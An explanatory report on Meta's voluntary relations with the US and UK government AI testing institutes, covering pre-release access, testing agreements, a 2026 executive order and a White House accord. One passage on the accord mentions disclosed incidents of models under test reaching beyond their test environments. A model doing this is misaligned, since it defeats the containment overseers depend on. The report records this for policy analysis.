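# Meta's relationship with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes

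## The two institutes and Meta's membership of the US consortium

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Both governments announced their institutes around the time of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is a large developer of the kind of models the institutes test. It built the Llama family and, in April 2026, introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a successor family called Muse. Meta's cooperation with both institutes has been voluntary and much of it is confidential, so the public evidence is incomplete.

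The British institute, first called the AI Safety Institute, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had assembled earlier in 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, Fortune (2025) reported, said it would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. UK AISI stands for both names.

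The American institute has had three names, the first of which was the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST (2024) traced the institute's origin to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and described its job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The institute is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the title of its NIST web page.

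Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. Britain set up its institute without legislation, and the institute studies models that developers share with it or that are already public. The American institute's tasks include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A federal framework for testing the most advanced models, which the White House finalised in August 2026, is also voluntary. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had not released the text.

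The American institute's independence has also come into question. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, described CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department and said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Access, pledges and agreements

Pre-deployment access means letting an outside tester use a model before its public release. The tester gives the model questions and tasks, tries to get past its safeguards, and reports the results to the developer. If this happens some weeks before launch, the developer has time to act on the findings before the public uses the model, by retraining it, adding protections or postponing the release.

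A company can be on good terms with an institute without giving it any such access. It can join a consortium of many organisations that advise a standards agency on how to measure AI. It can make a public pledge, as Meta and other developers did at summits in 2023 and 2024. Nobody can enforce such a pledge, and it may not specify which models it covers or when a tester would see them. Or the company can sign a voluntary testing agreement that allows one institute to test the company's models.

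Press coverage often treats these ties as equivalent, but some are much stronger evidence than others that an institute had access to a model. A testing agreement comes closest to access because it sets the terms in advance, but a signed agreement does not prove that a test took place. A model may also be tested without an agreement, since a company can share it informally.

The timing of tests matters especially for Meta because it released Llama as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, a test after launch can still prevent harm, because the company can filter requests, change the model or withdraw it. It cannot do this with copies that people have already downloaded. Users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards, and a later correction reaches only those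 who choose to install it. Testing an open-weight model after release can still warn the public and improve the next model. Meta launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights at first, so timing matters less for that model.

### The consortium's terms

Meta's longest documented tie to either institute is its membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. On 2 November 2023, NIST called for members and described the consortium as a core element of the institute, which had been announced the day before (NIST, 2023). NIST's formal notice in the Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gave the aim as a "new measurement science" of shared methods and metrics for judging whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. Members would help to write guidelines for industry, build benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, and make testing environments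 available. They would also work on authenticating digital content and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

Any organisation with something to contribute could apply to join the consortium by sending NIST a letter of interest describing the role it wanted, the expertise it would bring and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST said it would select participants from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, so membership did not reflect a judgement about how safe an applicant's models were.

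Each selected organisation then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it does not pay the partner.

The notice listed what NIST expected members to contribute:

- technical expertise in one or more of some twenty areas, from AI safety and red-teaming to psychometrics and economic analysis;
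- "models, data and/or products" to support and demonstrate ways of making AI systems safe and trustworthy;
- infrastructure for consortium projects;
- facility space, and the hosting of researchers, workshops and conferences.

This list includes models, so a member could have supplied one. But a company could supply data or products instead, and the notice contained no request for unreleased models. It did provide for the evaluation of "test systems and prototypes", with the stated purpose of informing future work on measurement. The consortium's tasks did not include deciding whether a particular product was fit to launch.

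NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On 8 February 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the consortium with more than 200 members, by NIST's count. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in the agency's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing* that the consortium would connect the institute's own research and testing to the wider community working on AI safety.

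Crouse (2024), in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, listed Meta among the members, alongside Apple, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The article also carried a statement from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg called cooperation between industry, government and civil society essential to common standards and wrote that Meta was "enthusiastic about being part of this consortium". The statement did not mention giving anyone a model. (Crouse dates the institute itself to 7 February 2024. That was the day NIST announced its leadership, three months after the institute's own announcement.)

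### What the consortium did, and what became of it

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* is the fullest official account of the consortium's first year. The meeting took place at the University of Maryland in December 2024. By then the consortium had more than 290 members, who had worked in five areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models.

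Members presented three main pieces of work at the meeting. The first was a template for organisations to report voluntarily how they manage the risks of generative AI. The second was on evaluating whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and covered capability assessment, threat modelling and test design. The third was on safeguards against deliberate misuse, particularly of models "deployed as a service". A company that deploys a model this way keeps the weights and can monitor how people use it. Meta was giving Llama's weights away, so this work applied less directly to its own releases.

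All three pieces are about methods. In its account, NIST gives no test results for any company's model and does not attribute any of the work to a named member.

Little else about the consortium's activity is public. In 2023 NIST promised that its work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in 2026 that the agency had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. This is slightly overstated, since an account of the December meeting was published, but it fairly describes the record as a whole.

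After the administration changed in January 2025, the consortium's vocabulary changed first. In early March NIST sent members a revised agreement and, as Biometric Update reported, told the scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. By June some official material no longer used the consortium's name. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) mentions only "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members". The administration kept the consortium, though, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations, gave it a role in developing measurement science to promote AI development.

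The relaunch came on 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. The stated emphasis moved to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. Six task groups took over the work. They cover:

- preliminary drafts of standards for testing AI systems;
- tools for assessing risks and impacts;
- open questions in evaluation methods;
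- the flaws of language models used in intelligence analysis;
- templates for documenting models and datasets;
- chemical and biological security.

NIST described the last of these groups as a restart. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. Both phrases imply that the consortium had been doing little for some time before then.

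The consortium kept its new name after the "super intelligence" order, but its membership page changed. In the version that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, the expertise sought includes "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance". The list of wanted skills no longer includes AI safety, fairness or red-teaming, and now includes security vulnerabilities. The page also no longer contains the promise of open and transparent work, and only members can now see the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

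### Meta's membership today

Meta is still a member, according to the list NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has about 190 names, roughly a hundred fewer than NIST reported in late 2024, and includes no explanation for the drop. One likely cause is that existing members, though they did not have to reapply in 2026, had to sign an amendment accepting the changes to the consortium. Some may have declined or not followed up. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and which Crouse had named among the 2024 members, is no longer listed. Meta's presence on the list suggests that it signed the amendment and so chose to remain under the new terms.

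What Meta has contributed to the consortium is unknown, and nothing on the public record shows that it supplied a model, a dataset or a test. Its letter of interest would have described what it planned to bring, and its agreement should name every employee who takes part, since NIST requires this of all members. Neither document is in the material NIST has published about the consortium. Meta can't easily disclose its contribution now, because the amended agreement limits members' public statements about the consortium to a set text with their own name inserted, and members must send NIST a draft of any opinion piece for clearance before publishing it. Meta's silence is therefore weak evidence that it contributed nothing.

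Membership has given Meta a formal channel since February 2024 for advising the US government on standards for measuring AI. Other members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the New York Public Library, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. Membership is very weak evidence that Meta handed over a model. The standard text of the amended agreement includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". OpenAI and Anthropic had both been members since the launch, but each signed a separate agreement in August 2024 to let US AISI test its models.

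## Reports on whether Meta gave the UK institute early access

UK AISI aimed from the start to test models before their release, so the main measure of Meta's cooperation is whether it gave the institute early access. Press reports from spring 2024 indicate that Meta had not done so by then. The British government has since declined to say whether that changed. No public document shows a testing agreement between Meta and UK AISI, or a UK test of a Meta model before launch.

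### What Meta promised

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, Meta and other AI companies met government leaders to discuss safety testing. The chair's statement from that meeting, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the closest thing to a written pledge. It says that government tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

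The phrase comes from a passage in which governments recognise a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for Meta's models points to the United States. The next lines preserve the responsibilities of countries where people use a model, so Britain kept some grounds for testing American ones. Developers accept responsibility for devising and conducting safety tests, but no company undertakes in the statement to give an unreleased model to UK AISI or anyone else.

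Many people took it to be a firmer deal than that. The UK government's press release described a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. In *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, the law firm Pinsent Masons described a "landmark new agreement" under which officials would examine the models, and listed Meta among the companies that had agreed. UK AISI later referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley".

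Meta described its policies in a paper for the British government shortly before the summit. Meta (2023) said that employees, contractors and outside vendors had red-teamed Llama 2, and that tests of whether it could help produce weapons had turned up only "marginal" findings. Meta had also submitted the model to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people attacked it and its competitors in August 2023, the month after Llama 2's release. The paper repeated a pledge Meta had made to the White House to "work toward" telling companies and governments about risks. Its sections on testing and information sharing do not include an offer to let a government test a model early.

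The third text is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Meta and 15 other companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them. They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including evaluations by "their home governments". The text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Meta is again the United States. Companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments take part in assessing their models. A company could therefore keep this commitment without involving UK AISI, provided it explained what it did.

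None of these documents bound Meta to give UK AISI access before release. Meta may have given a private assurance. In an online discussion of the supposed pledges, one participant recalled hearing from people in AI policy, including some at UK AISI, that companies had made such commitments, but no text of one has surfaced.

### The press reports of 2024

In February 2024 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the companies, reported that several developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, were pressing UK AISI for details about its tests. According to China Daily's summary of the story, they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults. The sources also said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of a test.

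The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended its approach, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The government told the newspaper that it would expect developers to act on any risks the institute found "ahead of launching". MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* repeated that reply and added that Google DeepMind had acknowledged working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta had declined to comment.

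The story suggests that Meta was discussing the terms of testing, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already refused. The story does not show that Meta had handed over a model.

In late April 2024, Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given UK AISI access for pre-release testing, although both were about to launch new models. Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release either, but was working with it on how such testing might operate. That left Google DeepMind as the only large developer known to have shared models early. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, soon cited the story as evidence of the limits of a voluntary system. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* quoted it as saying that three of the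 four major developers had failed to provide "the agreed pre-release access", although the Bletchley statement contains no promise to provide it.

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models on 18 April, days before Politico's story appeared. Unless the reporters wrote their line about an imminent launch before then, they probably meant the larger model still in training, which Meta released on 23 July as Llama 3.1 405B. If the four sources were right, people could download the April models before UK AISI had tested them. The story doesn't show whether the institute saw the July model before its release, because Meta had three more months to share it.

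UK AISI's own account from May 2024 is consistent with Politico's. AISI published results for models that were already public and said it had also tested "a frontier model before it was deployed", without naming the model or the company. It also reported "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing, which could equally describe negotiations or access.

A writer on an internet forum disputed Politico's story, saying they had heard privately that it was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. The writer attributed this to people at UK AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and said that secrecy about unreleased models made it hard to say more. The claim is anonymous and second-hand, and it does not directly show whether Meta shared models, since it would be true if OpenAI or Anthropic had shared one and Meta had not.

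### Clegg's argument for dealing with the US institute

Nick Clegg of Meta, a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". His comments read more like a justification for not giving Britain access than a denial of Politico's claim.

The argument has some force, because each institute that tests a model needs time with it and a company preparing a launch has little to spare. The Bletchley statement also gave the leading role to the country where a developer works, as did the Seoul commitments a few weeks after Clegg spoke. Meta has since made a related point about regulation. In February 2026 Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that Meta does not build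 separate models for Britain, France and the United States and so needs "a consistent global approach" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026).

A single point of contact would work well if the institute that received a model could share it with the other. The US and UK governments had signed a partnership on 1 April 2024, the same month as Clegg's remarks, and UK AISI's notice about it lists "share model access" among the partnership's aims. The fuller official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), does not mention model access. It provides for at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model" and for sharing information in accordance with each country's laws "and contracts". A company's contract with one institute could therefore prevent that institute from sharing an unreleased model with the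 other.

UK AISI could have gotten early access to Llama through the partnership only if Meta had given the model to the US institute and allowed it to share the model. There is no sign that this had happened by April 2024. The US institute reached its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic only that August, and Meta's known tie to it was the consortium. Clegg's argument may explain why Meta kept its distance from UK AISI, but it is not evidence that the US institute tested Llama 3 instead.

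The two institutes have also worked together less closely since then. Both belong to an international network of such bodies, formed in 2024, that runs joint testing exercises. Rachovitsa notes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the United States took no part in the second and third, while Britain helped lead both. This makes a test by the American institute a poorer substitute for a British one.

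Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a different objection in the same Politico story, calling pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". This logistical objection makes the lack of access in April 2024 look less like a deliberate refusal, at least in Anthropic's case. The difficulty turned out to be manageable, since Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, later gave UK AISI models before release while also working with the US institute. Meta could presumably have done the same, so its reliance on the American relationship was a choice.

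### What British officials have disclosed since

There is less public information about Meta and UK AISI after mid-2024. In November 2024, a minister told senior lawmakers that Britain might keep its voluntary arrangement with developers. Hersey (2024), in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*, named Meta as part of the arrangement, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but gave no example of a test.

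The most direct official question came in January 2026, when a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

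This answer covered all four companies, at least two of which had given the institute early access to some of their models, so it is not evidence against Meta in particular. Narayan used the same words about xAI's Grok in March, as Parallel Parliament recorded.

The government does name models and companies when it chooses to, however:

- In June 2026 it told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a "handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
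- In July, by the account in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that the institute gets pre-deployment access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- In another answer, the government put the number of models tested at more than 30, from companies "including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic", as Parallel Parliament recorded.

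Meta's absence from these statements suggests that it had not become a regular provider of early access. The inference is only moderately strong, because official lists can be incomplete. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from a Washington think tank, reported access agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and also Microsoft, which the government's two lists leave out. CEPA did not list Meta either.

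One ministerial remark suggests that Meta may have given the institute early access. On 20 May 2026 Narayan told the House of Commons that UK AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies prior to the deployment of models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Meta had introduced Muse Spark the month before, so "all the frontier companies" might well include Meta. But a company can engage with an institute just by talking to it, and Narayan's narrower list in July is the better guide to which companies had supplied models.

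Meta has not claimed more than this. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' record of the February 2026 hearing, Sherman praised UK AISI as a "global thought leader" and mentioned that it and other institutes had used Llama in a joint exercise. Sherman called Llama an open-source model and did not claim that the institutes had received it early. Nobody on the committee asked directly about early access, so the omission is only weak evidence that the institutes did not have it.

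Narayan appeared before the same committee that afternoon and called UK AISI "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment". The minister saw no reason to change the institute's design to improve that access, according to the uncorrected transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. By July, eWeek reported, Narayan accepted that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Until Parliament passes such a law, Meta can decide model by model whether to involve the institute. Meta's next decisions may matter more than those on Muse Spark. In October 2026 it announced Muse Wonder, which it ranks alongside ChatGPT and Claude, but had not said whether it would publish the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

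### Google and Anthropic have also missed tests

Google, like Meta, has released a major model without giving UK AISI early access. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and later told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after that date. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that 60 lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. Google later gave the institute early access to Gemini 3.

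More recently, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the newspaper's account that British officials feared that American AI companies more widely were becoming protectionist. Anthropic had not explained its decision. The government replied that it still worked closely with the company and that the institute had done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week.

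The Financial Times called this the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, but that overlooks Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claimed only that it was a first for an Anthropic model, which still conflicts with Politico's account of the models Anthropic released in March 2024.

Anthropic reportedly chose to give American testers, but not British ones, access to a model, which resembles the policy Clegg had described two years earlier. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, expects this to happen more often because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride says any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than another two years "is unserious".

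Still, the missed tests at Google and Anthropic are exceptions. The British government has publicly confirmed that both companies gave early access to other models, but it has not confirmed any early access from Meta. A missed test also mattered more for Llama 3, because Meta released its weights, than for the models whose weights Google and Anthropic kept.

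## Meta and the US institute's testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign testing agreements with US AISI, which announced the agreements on 29 August 2024. Under each memorandum of understanding, the institute would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing models' risks. The institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

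Meta did not join the companies that signed testing agreements with the US institute, although Clegg had called the institute Meta's principal relationship only four months earlier. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 with no public testing agreement in place. It still had not signed one in June 2026, when a spokesperson said the company was working on it.

### The change to CAISI

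Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced the institute's new name, CAISI, and its new mission on 3 June 2025. He complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said CAISI would help American companies innovate. Its safety work would focus on national security risks. It also took on work related to international competition, such as assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI later examined the Chinese model DeepSeek and found it weaker in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

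Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes. Clegg had complained about multiple jurisdictions, so this should have made an agreement more attractive to Meta. CAISI's promise to defend American companies against foreign rules should have done the same, but the next companies to sign were Meta's competitors.

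### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to carry out other research.

NIST said developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A finished model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers can't easily tell from that version alone whether it has the ability to help. Removing the refusals lets them measure that ability. These tests are especially informative for open-weight models like Llama, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

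The agreements also support testing in classified settings and allow evaluators from other parts of government to take part, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations in CAISI's 2025 mandate. Later that month, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's own experts do not necessarily have access to the classified information they would need to judge some risks, a weakness that these arrangements address.

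It is unclear how new the three agreements were. NIST called them new but said they built on "previously announced partnerships" that CAISI had renegotiated. Nextgov/FCW took this to mean that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had earlier agreements of their own, but NIST may have meant the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the ones it had announced publicly. Either way, five large American developers now had agreements, and Meta did not.

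NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not break the figure down by company, so the total does not show whether CAISI had tested any of Meta's models.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes "new and expanded partnerships" with both the American and British governments. Microsoft therefore works with both institutes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

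### Zuckerberg's reported call to Trump

While CAISI was signing these agreements, the White House was preparing a broader arrangement. A draft executive order would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The administration took up the idea after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the plan.

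President Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. According to Kahn, who drew partly on other press accounts, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called Trump to argue against the order. Musk and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Kahn does not report Zuckerberg's reasons.

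The call suggests that Zuckerberg opposed this order, but it is poor evidence that Meta was unwilling to deal with CAISI. Musk reportedly lobbied against the order too, and xAI had signed with CAISI sixteen days earlier. The order would have involved more of the government than CAISI's agreements did, and the intelligence agencies were competing with the Commerce Department to run the tests. A company could therefore reasonably accept an agreement with CAISI and still oppose the order.

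### June 2026: the order and the pressure on Meta

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order that cut the review window from 90 days to a maximum of 30. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The order also stated that the new framework was not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which answered Sacks's main objection, at least in its wording. Officials had 60 days to decide which models the framework would cover and how the reviews would run.

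Three weeks later, on 23 June, the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Mickle, Tan and Frenkel) relied on four unnamed people who knew about the request. They said officials had made the request by email and that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models. Meta's policy team was negotiating with the Commerce Department, and it was unclear whether they would reach a deal.

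Meta did not deny any of this. Its spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company shared the administration's goal of American leadership in secure AI, was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". Meta also sent the statement to Reuters, where Singh reported it the same day, so the Times is not the only source for it.

The statement shows that an agreement had been proposed and that Meta had not signed it by 23 June, so Meta introduced Muse Spark in April without it in force. The statement does not rule out an informal test. Two government officials told the Times that companies had been submitting models for several months as a "goodwill gesture", though neither was quoted as saying that Meta had done so.

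The claim that officials were pressing Meta rests on the Times's sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, noted that Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails contained. Ben Kass, a spokesperson for the Commerce Department, said that CAISI regularly talked to companies about voluntary agreements and that the story was "not unusual". Both accounts could be true, since a company can feel pressured by a routine government request.

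OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all made their agreements public, which supports the description of Meta as the last holdout. But that description depends on which companies count as major developers. The Times did not list Amazon or Nvidia, which also build AI models.

It is not known why Meta took longer than the others. The timing of the request may reflect Meta's recent return to competitiveness, as the Times wrote that Muse Spark nearly matched the models of its main rivals. Meta also had reasons to be cautious. Nobody yet knew which agency would lead the reviews or what standards it would apply, and cooperation had not protected Anthropic. Anthropic gave its Fable 5 model to the administration for review and then, in June, had less than 90 minutes to close access to it. According to the Times, a paper by Amazon researchers about a vulnerability in the model prompted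 this. The episode could also have encouraged Meta to cooperate, by showing that the government had other ways to act against a model it was worried about.

### July and August: a launch and an unpublished framework

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, sixteen days after saying it hoped to sign soon. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company based its decision to release the model on its own safety framework. Before the launch, Meta gave access to "a small set of external users", whom the report's governance section does not identify. Without its safeguards, the model might have reached Meta's "high risk" threshold in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, the areas CAISI was set up to test.

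OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day after working closely with the government, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Meta may have done something similar for Muse Spark 1.1, but no comparable public account exists. The new federal process did not yet exist when Meta launched the model, so the launch could not have broken its rules.

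On 4 August, companies met officials in Washington to go over the draft framework. Forlini's sources said Meta attended, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The White House planned to show the text only to companies that might take part. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

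Meta's attendance shows that it was still talking to the government and had probably seen at least a draft, but not that it agreed to submit anything. The secrecy also makes Meta's later conduct harder to judge, since the company could have accepted or declined the framework without the public knowing.

General web searches on 6 December 2026, more than five months after Brennan's statement, found no announcement of a signed agreement between Meta and the institute. This is only moderate evidence that Meta had not signed. CAISI publicised its May agreements, and Meta would have had good reason to publicise its own after the "last holdout" stories. But either side could have kept an agreement private, and the searches could easily have missed a brief mention in a less prominent document.

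### The accord of 29 September

Meta was much more visible in the next federal initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of voluntary commitments. Zuckerberg signed it for Meta on 29 September, alongside Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

Zuckerberg apparently did much of the work behind the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he spoke with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the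 text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

Under the accord, each company is to put four layers of control in place. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives a close account of the text:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by the model;
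- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause on hacking to recent incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. The accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), said the companies would be "policing each other".

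None of the four layers requires a company to give a model to CAISI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, although it attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Meta signed the accord and had no announced CAISI agreement. Signing one is therefore weak evidence of a company's position on the other. Zuckerberg's role makes it harder to describe Meta as hostile to all outside scrutiny. It fits better with a preference for scrutiny that the company arranges itself, although Brennan's statement in June shows that Meta was at least considering government scrutiny too.

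### The December deadlines, and how auditors differ from CAISI

The accord had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies also set a January date for board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

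If Meta meets the first deadline, an outside body will be checking its safety work by the end of the year. That would be a real change, but it would not replace a CAISI test. An auditor under the accord examines whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, while CAISI tests what the model can do, often with the safeguards removed. An auditor who confirmed that the company's own tests ran as planned might not notice dangerous abilities that those tests had missed. A CAISI test, in turn, would not necessarily reveal that a company was failing to act on its own warnings.

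CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation before release, whereas the accord calls for controls during training and deployment but does not require an audit before each launch. This gap matters most for any model whose weights Meta publishes.

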